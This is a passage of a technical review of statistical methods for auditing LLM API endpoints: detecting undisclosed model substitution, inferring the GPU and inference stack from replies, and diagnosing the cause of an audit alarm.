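Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, apply the same idea to the wording of prompts. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and it answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% when they wrote the name as "R.A. Fisher". (In one version, they also changed "great" to "a great man".) About 210 answers to each wording would be enough to detect this difference 80% of the time. They call such a difference statistically significant but not operationally significant, because the user regards the two questions as the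 same.

Their test starts from a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. It samples $m$ of them and measures how far the new prompt is from the nearest one:

$$T=\min_{1\le j\le m}\left|\hat p_j-\hat p'\right|$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the observed share of "Yes" answers to prompt $j$, and $\hat p'$ is the share for the new prompt. The test reports a difference only if $T$ exceeds a cutoff. If the number of answers per prompt stays the same, sampling more prompts lowers the test's power, because some $\hat p_j$ is more likely to be close to $\hat p'$ by chance.

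Allowing more honest configurations also reduces the test's power, because the threshold has to keep false alarms low under every one of them. In an invented example, a test counts the odd-looking replies in a batch of 200. The 95th percentile of this count is 3 under configuration A and 9 under configuration B. To keep false alarms at or below 5% under both, the auditor has to set the threshold at 9.

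Suppose the provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, so that 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. Ignoring any odd replies from the claimed model, the auditor catches the provider only if at least 10 of those 20 look odd. If each has a 40% chance of looking odd, this happens 24% of the time. With a threshold of 3, four odd replies would be enough, and the auditor would catch the provider 98% of the time. The higher threshold lowers the detection rate even when the endpoint uses configuration A.

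### Removing the shared shift first

The drawback would be smaller if A and B produced similar counts. *API-TAIL*, a method TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, reduces the differences between honest configurations before counting. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the endpoint, with one reply to each of, say, 200 prompts.

The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the model and calculates the *surprisal* of each token, which is its negative logprob at temperature $T$. Let $s_t(T)$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$. Let $H_t(T)$ and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ be the mean and variance that the surprisal would have if the model itself had drawn the token. The score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

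$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left[s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

If the model generated the reply at temperature $T$, the score approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it should typically be near 0 and rarely exceed 3.

Suppose a model chooses between the same two tokens at each of 30 positions, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. The average reply contains three of the unlikely tokens and scores 0, while a reply with eight scores 3.04. If an honest provider runs this model at a temperature of 1.5, the unlikely token's probability rises to 18.8%. When the auditor scores these replies at $T=1$, about 19% of them score above 3, or 38 in a batch of 200. Scoring them at $T=1.5$ reduces this to about 0.2%.

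API-TAIL therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the total score of the $N$ replies closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N}z_r(T)\right|$$

Truncation, penalties and system prompts tend to shift all the replies together, so the fitted temperature absorbs part, but not all, of their effect. A substitute model that answers a tenth of the requests has less influence on the fit. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the substitute raised the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57. Many of the substitute's replies still stood out because they contained tokens that were unlikely in context under the claimed model at any reasonable temperature.

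The test statistic $K$ is the number of replies with $z_r(\hat T)>3$. To set the threshold, the auditor generates replies locally under every configuration in $C$, simulates many honest audits of each, and finds the 95th percentile of $K$. Whichever configuration has the highest percentile sets the threshold:

$$\tau=\max_{c\in C}\,q_{0.95}(K\mid c)$$

API-TAIL flags the endpoint when $K>\tau$, the same rule as in the invented example. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 odd replies in 200.

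The method of fitting the temperature mattered a great deal. Maximum likelihood, the standard choice, gives more weight to long replies and to replies with many uncertain tokens, while API-TAIL weights all replies equally. The two methods chose almost the same temperatures, but honest endpoints with penalties or a default system prompt produced more odd replies under maximum likelihood, which raised the threshold. For long Qwen replies, the threshold rose from 5 to 10, and the power to detect a 10% substitution fell from 69% to 6%. Without fitting, power was zero in three of the four test settings.

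### Tests on live endpoints

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They based this classification on the providers' documentation and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that all 26 were honest. One kind of request allowed up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and the other allowed up to 400 tokens with the provider's default sampling settings. They also collected replies from six substitute models on seven endpoints, for a total of 143,955 replies.

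They then simulated audits of 100, 200 and 400 requests from these replies. With 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma endpoint with long replies. The next highest was 3.5%, for the Qwen developer's own endpoint with short replies. Only one other rate was above 1%. The target was at most 5% under each configuration in $C$. Most real endpoints were well below that, as expected when the most extreme configuration sets the threshold.

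To test substitution, the researchers replaced a random 5%, 10% or 25% of the claimed model's replies with replies from the substitute model. The table gives the power with 200 requests and 10% substitution.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
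| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The median of the 16 figures is 99%, but six of them involve a model from a different family, which is easy to detect. The previous release of the same model is the hardest to detect. With 400 requests, power against the copy from another provider rose to 62% for short replies and 93% for long ones. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

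API-TAIL failed against one deployment, Qwen3.6-27B served from its developer's platform with default settings. For every audit size, the test's power was at most 1% at 10% substitution and at most 7% at 25%. Mei and colleagues do not give a cause, but the default settings are a likely one, because the test caught the same deployment 42% of the time when replies were short and the temperature was fixed at 0.5. API-TAIL counts only unusually surprising replies. If the platform mostly returns high-probability tokens, few replies from a closely related model would score above 3.

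Mei and colleagues also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test to the short replies and calibrated both on the same set $C$. Neither had any power against a 10% substitution with 200 requests. However, both tests were designed for a different setting, in which an endpoint is compared with one reference or, at most, two. They react to any change in the distribution, so calibrating them on a set that includes several temperatures and penalties raises their thresholds a lot. Model Equality Testing also had only two replies per prompt from each side, compared with ten in its original experiments. In a separate trial with ten replies per prompt and a smaller set of 11 configurations, it still had no power against the two substitutes tested, even at 25% substitution.

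### What the set covers

$C$ contained 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and type of request. They covered several temperatures and truncation settings, a default system prompt, FP8 and 4-bit integer weights, and five combinations of presence and repetition penalties, which were included because providers use them. When Mei and colleagues removed the five penalty configurations from $C$, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint, which has a presence penalty of about 1.5, in 26.9% of short-reply audits, compared with 3.5% when they were included.

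This result also shows how much the method depends on the auditor knowing what providers do. Mei and colleagues knew to include the penalties because they had already studied one of the endpoints in their test. Including one example system prompt in $C$ was not enough. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply audits. The researchers had put that endpoint in a separate group, so it does not count toward the 6.9% maximum, but a customer might well consider it honest.

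Accepting one form of quantization didn't prevent API-TAIL from flagging others either. It rarely flagged endpoints with weights in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, when replies were short. With long replies, it flagged the five FP4 Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, although four of the five also ignored the temperature setting or added a system prompt. Because $C$ includes some 4-bit weights, API-TAIL is not suited to catching a provider that quantizes the right model without disclosing it.

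None of the configurations in $C$ changed the GPU or inference engine. The evidence that API-TAIL tolerates such changes comes from the 26 live endpoints, which independent providers run, probably on varied equipment. This tolerance is also plausible because the median shift between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured is far too small to turn many ordinary replies into ones that score above 3.

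### Matching the reference instead

The auditor can list likely temperatures and penalties in advance, but not every conversation that a customer might have. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (November 2026), Tian found that earlier turns of a conversation can change a model's replies enough for the model to fail a fingerprinting test. Tian treated each of nine models as the claimed model and calibrated several tests on new conversations. The tests were then applied to the same models partway through their own longer conversations, usually at the fifth turn, so every alarm in the table is false.

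| Test, calibrated on new conversations | Honest models flagged in longer conversations |
|---|---|
| Random-number questions | More than 15% of the time for five of nine models; 100% for Gemma-3-27B |
| LLMmap's prompts | 35–100% |
| Model Equality Testing | 55–100%, for all nine models |
| KBF-style factual questions | 25% for Gemma-3-27B and 11% for Qwen3-32B, the only two tested |

When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of longer ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 began answering 37 almost every time it was asked for a random integer. The number a model gives most often can therefore depend on the context as well as on the model. Answers to the factual questions were more stable. With KBF's own threshold, which allows for the reference's inconsistency, the false-alarm rates were 0% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen.

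Conversation history can also hide a real substitution. A reseller could send the first four turns to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, this would cut the cost by 52% to 61%, because the customer's software resends the whole history with every request, which makes later turns more expensive. A text classifier recognized Claude Haiku 5.5 as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of cases when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but in only 54% when it had taken over from Sonnet.

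The substitute seems to imitate the style of the earlier replies. When another model restated Sonnet's or GPT-6.1 Sol's turns in its own words, the substitute's next reply looked much less like the claimed model's. When Tian had a third model rewrite the history in its own style, the substitute's reply became more like that third model's. Only 1.3% of the eight-token sequences in DeepSeek's replies had appeared in the history, so direct copying does not explain the effect.

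Adding thousands of possible histories to $C$ would make the threshold very high. But the auditor knows exactly what has been said in the conversation, and can give the same history to a trusted copy. Tian's test, Lineup, does this. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the history and the latest message to the developer's official API $m$ times. A scoring function $s$, such as a classifier's confidence that the claimed model wrote the text, then ranks the reseller's reply $y$ among the reference replies $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

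$$u=\frac{\#\{j:s(y_j)<s(y)\}+V\left(\#\{j:s(y_j)=s(y)\}+1\right)}{m+1}$$

The symbol $\#$ means "the number of", and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller's reply scores below all four references, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 0.2. If it scores above two of them and below the other two, $u$ is a random number between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the reseller is honest, its reply is one more draw from the same source as the references and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. $u$ is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the scoring function. A poor scoring function makes the test miss more substitutes but does not increase false alarms.

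To combine $k$ turns, Lineup uses Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln u$ over the turns and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. For four turns, the 5% threshold is 15.5. One turn is rarely enough, because with four references even a substitute that always scores lowest has only a 25% chance of getting a $u$ below 0.05. Over four turns, it would exceed the combined threshold about 96% of the time.

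Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. With four audited turns and four references per turn, it flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. It flagged 97% of the sessions in which GPT-6 Luna replaced Sol, but 57% of those in which MiniMax M3 did. An audit took 16 reference calls and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A variant that compared the replies' embeddings with an MMD statistic flagged all 240 sessions with a substitute and 5% of honest sessions.

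A fixed threshold can do almost as well as Lineup if the auditor calibrates it on honest conversations of the same kind from the same period. In an analysis of the same sessions, the threshold caught 77% of substitutions and Lineup caught 82%. Unlike the threshold, Lineup doesn't need honest conversations for calibration.

The references must also match the endpoint's reasoning effort and sampling settings, and Tian recommends collecting them within a minute of the audited reply. The evidence for such strict timing is weak. In an earlier run with references two to four days old, Lineup flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more flags would occur by chance about 12% of the time. That run also used a different reasoning setting from the main experiment.

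### Choosing between the two strategies

With a wider set of reference configurations, the auditor doesn't need to know the endpoint's actual settings, as long as the set includes something close to them. A matched reference avoids the loss of power, but the auditor has to be able to reproduce the right conditions. Token-DiFR, for example, regained its power to detect a small change in temperature when Karvonen and colleagues gave the verifier the same GPU setup as the provider. Customers can rarely do this because they don't know which GPU served a request and can't easily copy a hidden system prompt.

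An auditor can combine the two strategies by matching everything that is visible, such as the prompt, the history, the requested settings and the date, and using a set of configurations for everything else. The set then doesn't have to cover any condition that the auditor has matched.

Choosing a different scoring function can also make a test more tolerant without enlarging the set. On local models, Tian changed the temperature, truncation, system prompt or weight precision without changing the model. With the classifier's score, Lineup rejected 0% to 14% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% when nothing had changed. With a score based on the claimed model's own token probabilities, it rejected every session in which the temperature had changed. The first score depends mostly on which model wrote the reply, while the second also depends on how the provider ran it. Tian did not try a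 different GPU or engine.

### Which differences should count

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects an endpoint's output, including new hardware or software. They want disclosure for developers and researchers, and for regulators, who may assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. In their later work on border inputs, they also list GPU selection, compiler optimizations and routing errors alongside fine-tuning and quantization as changes to detect. Providers have often disclosed little. Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024, only two had announced optimizations that alter the distribution of replies.

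Mei and colleagues take the position of a provider that might be accused of fraud. There is no single correct way to serve a model, so an audit that accepts only one reference will flag ordinary engineering decisions as substitution. Wang and colleagues found such errors when they tested system prompts on five unchanged models. A prompt containing only a space was enough for Model Equality Testing to reject three of them, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens led the rank-based test to reject all five.

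Zhang and colleagues separate honest from dishonest configurations by what a dishonest reseller would gain. Under per-token billing, changing the temperature, decoding method or reasoning effort brings no extra profit, so their method, IRIS, does not target these changes. This criterion is useful for identifying motive, but it defines honesty poorly, because quantization saves money even when a provider advertises it, and a badly chosen temperature can spoil a customer's results without earning anyone money. Leaving a change off the list of targets also does not make a test insensitive to it, and IRIS could still tell most providers of the same model apart.

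These positions partly address different questions. An alarm can be very sensitive if it only prompts a request to explain a change, but not if it is taken to mean that the provider is cheating, because a false alarm would then be a false accusation. The positions do conflict over undisclosed settings that leave the weights alone but change what the customer gets, such as the Qwen developer's presence penalty. Chauvin and colleagues would want it disclosed, while Mei and colleagues add it to $C$ because real providers do such things. If $C$ is defined by common practice, any undisclosed change counts as honest once enough providers adopt it.

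A third view is that the user should decide which differences are acceptable. Acharyya and colleagues have the user of their test define the set of equivalent prompts, and Karvonen and colleagues say that the user must decide whether an unusual inference engine is acceptable noise. Tian suggests scoring by token probabilities only when the contract specifies the exact configuration. Leaving the decision to the user seems right for private audits, since a hospital that has validated a model at one precision has different needs from someone drafting emails. It works less well for public accusations, because two auditors could choose different standards and publish opposite verdicts on the same provider.

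The user also has to choose the set before seeing the results, because an auditor who has seen them could adjust it to produce the verdict they prefer. Mei and colleagues fixed their configurations and thresholds before scoring any replies. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main pool after seeing how large the scores were, though they explained the decision and published the results separately.

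Disclosure would help both providers and auditors. If a provider published its temperature, penalties, precision and system prompt, the auditor could replace most of the set of honest configurations with the stated one. In the invented example with configurations A and B, declaring A would lower the threshold from 9 to 3 and make an auditor four times as likely to catch the provider diverting a tenth of its requests.

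## Identifying the hardware and software from replies

Tests of a model's identity have to tolerate differences between serving stacks or match the endpoint's stack. An auditor can also use these differences to work out which GPU and software an endpoint runs on. This lets a customer check that a provider uses the hardware it advertises, and could help an auditor choose a suitable reference.

### Inputs on which two platforms disagree

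Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) introduced boundary samples in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*. These are inputs so close to the border between two of a neural network's labels that small numerical differences between machines change the label. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) developed this idea into a method for GPUs in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (HSPI).

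For image classifiers, HSPI constructs the inputs. Let $F_H(X)$ be the output for image $X$ on platform $H$, let $y$ be the label that $H$ gives, and let $y'$ be the label that a second platform $H'$ gives. The search changes the pixels step by step to increase

$$\ell(F_H(X),y')+\ell(F_{H'}(X),y)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when a platform gives a label a low probability. While the two platforms agree, increasing this sum moves the image away from their shared label and toward the border with another. Once they disagree, it pushes them further apart.

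These images always separated different number formats on the same GPU. They also separated an RTX 8000 from an H100, but not from an RTX 2080 Ti, which has the same generation of cores as the RTX 8000.

The method is unsuitable for language models. A prompt is made of separate tokens, so the search can't adjust it in tiny steps, and the search became unstable and used too much memory. Chauvin and colleagues later found border inputs for language models by trying random prompts. However, a prompt that is nearly tied on one endpoint may not get different answers from two particular GPUs.

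### Reading the stack from logits

For language models, HSPI uses logits instead. It prompts the model for random words, which brings the top tokens' logits closer together, and records the 256 highest logits at each position. It splits each logit into its sign, exponent and fraction, because different platforms produce different bit patterns. A support vector machine classifier then identifies the platform from groups of four replies.

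HSPI requires the auditor to know the model and run it on every candidate platform to collect training data, which takes about 60,000 tokens per platform. The endpoint must also return logits or logprobs. Most public endpoints return neither, and the rest usually return them for only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so HSPI has not been shown to work with the access customers normally have.

| Model and platforms | Combinations | Accuracy | Guessing |
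|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on three GPU types, with two number formats and three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| SGLang on two GPU types, with two number formats, two attention backends and two ways of dividing work among GPUs | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B on four GPU types, with two number formats | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |

The 83.9% averages two very different results. HSPI identified all nine BF16 combinations with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on the nine FP16 combinations was between 64% and 74%. FP16 rounds more finely than BF16, so replies from different stacks probably differ less. In the 70-billion-parameter test, two of the four GPU types each ran with a number of GPUs that no other type used, so the classifier may have relied partly on how the work was divided among GPUs.

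Zhang and colleagues needed training data produced at the target's batch size, which a customer can't observe. Some changes also had no effect on the output. For example, an image classifier running on one RTX 8000 gave the same results under different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes numerical deviations as unique to a GPU model, though not to an individual device. However, a table in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) shows that three GPU models, the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti, produced the same fingerprint when they ran the same software. With a newer version of PyTorch, the fingerprint changed but was still the same on all three.

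Shared fingerprints are a problem for a customer who wants to know whether a provider has used a cheaper card. They matter much less to an auditor choosing a reference, who can use either of two stacks that always produce the same numbers.

### Identifying the stack from text

It is hard to tell from ordinary text which provider is serving a model. Zhang and colleagues, who developed IRIS, trained a simple classifier on natural-language replies from nine commercial providers. It identified the right provider at most 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Identifying a provider from text alone therefore depends on prompts that make small numerical differences visible.

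In May 2026, Wimbauer and colleagues published a method that uses four kinds of prompt, each aimed at a different part of the computation:

| Prompt | Number | Stage | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a string of rare characters after unrelated text | 1,700 | Decode | 1 if the reply contains the string, otherwise 0 |
| Answer a yes/no question | 5,000 | Prefill | 1 if the reply starts with "yes", otherwise 0 |
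| Find a number in a long random text | 150 | Chunked prefill | 1 if the reply contains the number, otherwise 0 |
| Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | 100 | Reuse of cached keys and values | Repetitions completed, as a share of 100 |

The rare characters compete with other unlikely tokens, so small errors that build up during decoding can change which one the model picks. A yes/no answer takes only one decoding step, so any difference must come from how the system processed the prompt. The long texts trigger chunked prefill, in which the engine splits a prompt into pieces and processes them in turn.

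Each system is represented by 6,950 numbers between 0 and 1, one per prompt. Three random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, use these numbers to predict the inference engine, the attention backend and the GPU, respectively.

The researchers used four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention backends and three GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). Only ten pairs of engine and backend are compatible, which gives 30 systems across the three GPUs. On each system, they ran three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters in BF16.

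With greedy decoding, the method identified every component of every system for all three models. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that the task is then retrieval. The classifier has already seen each system's answers, and without sampling noise the system repeats them. This perfect accuracy therefore shows that the 30 systems differ from one another and are consistent under fixed conditions, but not how well the method would work on a system outside the training set.

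Far fewer prompts were enough to identify everything, as few as 113 for one model, although other models needed more. About ten prompts could reliably identify the engine, while identifying the backend and GPU took close to 100. The best prompts also depended on the model. They were almost all yes/no questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, needed the most long texts.

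### Accuracy under sampling

At temperatures above zero, the researchers collected 768 replies to each prompt for training and 50 from the system being identified. This table gives the accuracy averaged over the three models. The second column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common component, if each of the 30 systems appears equally often.

| Component | Most common | Greedy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
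|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 30% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 30% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The paper's introduction reports an accuracy of 76–80% in many configurations with sampling. The average accuracies for identifying the engine match this, but the averages for the other components are mostly lower. Accuracy also varied by model. At a temperature of 0.6, the method identified the GPU 77% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but about half the time for the other two models.

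Accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 replies per prompt, perhaps because the method makes a separate prediction from each set of replies and takes a majority vote. More votes won't correct a mistake that the classifier usually makes. Measuring how often each answer appears might work better. For example, the share of "Yes" answers in 50 replies to the World Cup question at a temperature of 1 would, about 90% of the time, correctly distinguish the two stacks that differed most. Few prompts show such a large difference, but an auditor could combine many prompts that show smaller ones.

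### Unfamiliar conditions

Wimbauer and colleagues also tested the method under conditions missing from its training data. All these tests used greedy decoding, except the one that changed the temperature.

**Batch size.** The researchers trained the classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256. The classifiers identified the engine with at least 90% accuracy for every model. Their accuracy for the GPU was 97% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 85% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and only 68% with Qwen3-4B, although the researchers describe the overall loss of accuracy as marginal. The test did not simulate changes in batch size while the model is generating a reply, which also occur on a live endpoint.

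One component, such as the A100, was removed from the training data, and the classifier was tested only on systems that included it. The classifier can't name a GPU it wasn't trained on, but it can still try to identify the engine and backend. Engine identification was the most robust.

Training at one temperature and testing at another reduced accuracy to 38–49% for the engine, 30–38% for the backend and 34–42% for the GPU. The backend and GPU results are hardly better than always naming the most common component. An auditor can usually avoid this problem by requesting a temperature of zero, but some endpoints that Mei and colleagues examined ignored the setting.

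The method also assumes that the auditor knows the system prompt. It was about 99.7% accurate with realistic prompts, such as instructions to act as a travel guide, when given their exact text. The experiments did not measure how much accuracy would fall if the prompt were unknown.

### Choosing a reference on the same stack

*Inference for Reasoning Models* provides further evidence that stack differences are systematic. In its tests, switching the attention backend from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the replies to 39% to 55% of mathematics prompts, depending on the model family. Repeating the test on one backend with a Qwen model changed less than 1% of replies. Collecting more replies from each backend would make such a difference clearer.

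If an auditor can identify the endpoint's stack, they can run the trusted copy on the same stack. This could restore some of the sensitivity that a test loses when it has to allow for differences between many stacks, as matching the setup did for Token-DiFR.

Nobody has yet shown this whole procedure working on a live endpoint, and a mistake in the first step would give the auditor the wrong reference. At a temperature of 0.6, based on the average accuracy for each component, the auditor would identify all three correctly only about 26% of the time if the errors were independent. Greedy prompts are therefore better for identifying the stack, even if the later model test uses sampled replies.

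The auditor should also use different prompts to choose the best-fitting stack and to test the model. Using the same replies for both makes the fit look better than it should, so a substitute may pass. The auditor still has to check that the endpoint uses only one stack, because no single reference will match replies from several stacks.

An auditor who can't reproduce the provider's hardware and software may still be able to recognize the provider. Leshin and colleagues compared several companies serving Kimi-K2-0905 over two days, and each company's fingerprints most closely matched others from the same company. This method doesn't require a list of GPUs or engines, but it shows only who is probably serving the model, not whether that company's copy is genuine.

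### Two unknowns

A tester has to know the model to identify the stack, but a strict test of the model requires knowing the stack or showing that it doesn't affect the result. Wimbauer and colleagues suggest identifying the model first with existing fingerprinting methods. But those methods can fail to distinguish a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy from the original, and the stack classifier would then compare replies with patterns from the wrong weights.

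The auditor could avoid this circularity if each stack left the same trace in every model. HSPI includes a related test, in which the classifier trained on some language models and had to identify the number format of others. Accuracy was 22.7% for Phi-3.5-mini and 60.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen2.5-7B probably scored higher because the training data included two smaller Qwen2.5 models but no other Phi model. If even number formats are hard to recognize in an unfamiliar model, GPUs are likely to be harder.

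Another possibility is to estimate the model and stack together. For replies $r_i$ to prompts $x_i$, the auditor would choose the model $m$ and stack $s$ that make the replies most likely:

$$(\hat m,\hat s)=\arg\max_{m,s}\prod_i P_{m,s}(r_i\mid x_i)$$

In this invented example, the endpoint serves a fine-tuned model on an A100, and the auditor sends five yes/no prompts with greedy decoding:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Matches |
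|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | |
| Genuine model, A100 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Genuine model, H100 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model, A100 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 |

An auditor who assumes the model is genuine will wrongly choose the H100. Adding the fine-tuned model to the list gives the right answer for both unknowns.

Existing methods infer some of a model's settings from its replies. API-TAIL estimates the temperature from the same replies that it uses to test the model. Estimating temperature is easier than identifying a GPU, because temperature is a single number that shifts all the replies predictably, whereas a new GPU makes different tokens more likely on different prompts. FLIPS identifies the model and its settings together, but all its experiments used one type of GPU and one engine. Either method could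 plausibly be extended to identify unknown hardware and software, but this hasn't been tested.

The number of combinations is a practical obstacle. With 94 candidate models and 30 stacks, an auditor would need reference answers from 2,820 systems. Roughly identifying the model first would reduce this to about 30. FLIPS already chooses the model before its settings, because Richardeau and colleagues found different models easier to tell apart than different versions of one model.

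*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) gives evidence that the first step can work across providers. The method collects one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and finds which of 94 models was most likely to give them. In an audit of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched the advertised model. For these 92, the advertised model typically scored 1.6 nats per question above the next-best match. That is about 25 times the median shift between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured, so a change of GPU alone should rarely affect the result.

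A stricter test compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and flagged 22 of the 96, including the four that had not matched. The other 18 appeared to serve the right model but still differed from their peers. An auditor might try to identify the hardware and software behind these 18, but the differences may have another cause. Parikh found, for instance, that DeepSeek V4 Flash used reasoning on almost every call at 11 endpoints and on none at three others. An auditor would have to match such settings before attributing the remaining difference to hardware.

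Starting with an approximate identification therefore seems a reasonable way to deal with substitution by a clearly different model. It helps less with changes about as small as the differences between stacks. To cover quantization, the auditor can add the common formats to the list. Given logits and a known model, HSPI distinguished FP16, BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions with at least 99.5% accuracy. Wimbauer and colleagues did not test quantized models, so it is unclear whether text alone would be enough to distinguish them.

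Fine-tuning is harder to identify because nobody can list every possible set of altered weights. If the replies fit the genuine model poorly on all 30 known stacks, the auditor can conclude that their source is missing from the list. That source could equally be a modified model or the genuine model on another stack.

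## Finding the cause of an alarm in a live service

After an alarm, an auditor can rule out some possible causes with a series of checks that take little effort before accusing a provider. The individual checks come from published methods and investigations, but nobody has yet measured how well the whole sequence works.

### Six checks

The auditor starts by repeating the test with new replies, which rules out most chance alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged endpoint fails two independent tests only 0.25% of the time. The repeat should use several new sessions, because some providers keep sending a session's requests to the same server, and one faulty server could then look like a fault in the whole service. An alarm that doesn't recur may have been due to chance, or to a fault that affects few requests or that the provider has already fixed.

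An auditor can run the same test on a control endpoint at the same time to check for problems on the auditor's side, such as an update to the test software or a template that inserts the date. A good control is the trusted reference, tested against its own earlier replies. If the control fails too, the alarm is not evidence against the provider.

The next check covers the prompt and the settings. Many APIs report each prompt's token count. If every count rises by the same amount, the provider has probably added hidden text or changed the chat template. If long prompts gain more tokens than short ones, the tokenizer has probably changed, and perhaps the model with it. Unchanged counts don't rule out a new prompt of the same length. The auditor can test the temperature setting by sending one prompt repeatedly at 0 and at 1 and seeing whether the replies vary more at 1. Kimi now requires an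 endpoint to pass such checks before its other tests begin.

An auditor who has the weights can then compare the replies with those from several local copies, run at different precisions and on at least two inference engines. If 8-bit copies fit better than BF16 copies on every engine, quantization is the likely cause. A single engine isn't enough, because BF16 weights in HuggingFace's library scored further from Karvonen and colleagues' reference than 4-bit weights did. The comparison should also include the model's previous release, which a provider that is slow to update may still be serving.

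A coarse identifier, such as KBF or LLMmap, tests whether the service is running a clearly different model. The auditor should compare its result with one from before the alarm. If both results identify the wrong model, a recent substitution doesn't explain the alarm. A result that matches the expected model doesn't rule out quantization or light fine-tuning.

Finally, the auditor can consult the provider. Reading the changelog takes minutes, so it is worth doing early, but a question to the provider will be more useful once the other checks have narrowed down the possible causes. An endpoint can keep its name when its model changes. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would answer requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` with the smaller V4.1 Flash. An identifier could correctly report a different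 model after that date, but the provider had disclosed the change. Changes within a model's line can be harder to notice. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) lists a snapshot from October 17 that DeepSeek serves under the general name `deepseek-flash`.

The results of these checks point to different causes:

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier matches; token counts unchanged; best fit is the advertised precision on another engine | Stack change | Light fine-tuning |
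| Identifier matches; lower-precision copies fit best on every engine | Quantization | An engine missing from the references |
| Every prompt gains the same number of tokens | New system prompt or template | Another model with the same tokenizer and a longer template |
| Two different identifiers newly name the same other model | Another model | A hidden prompt that misleads both |
| Identifier matches; no local copy fits | Ambiguous | Fine-tuning, hidden settings, unknown stack |
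| The alarm comes and goes | Ambiguous | Mixed hardware, a partial fault, diverted requests |

### How much an identifier adds

Suppose that changes to the serving stack are ten times as common as model swaps, and that a sensitive detector is equally likely to notice either. Of every 1,100 alarms, 1,000 then come from stack changes and 100 from swaps, so the probability of a swap is 9%. The auditor applies an identifier that reports a different model in 80% of swaps and 2% of stack changes. It flags 80 of the swaps and 20 of the stack changes, which raises the probability of a swap to 80%. In terms of odds,

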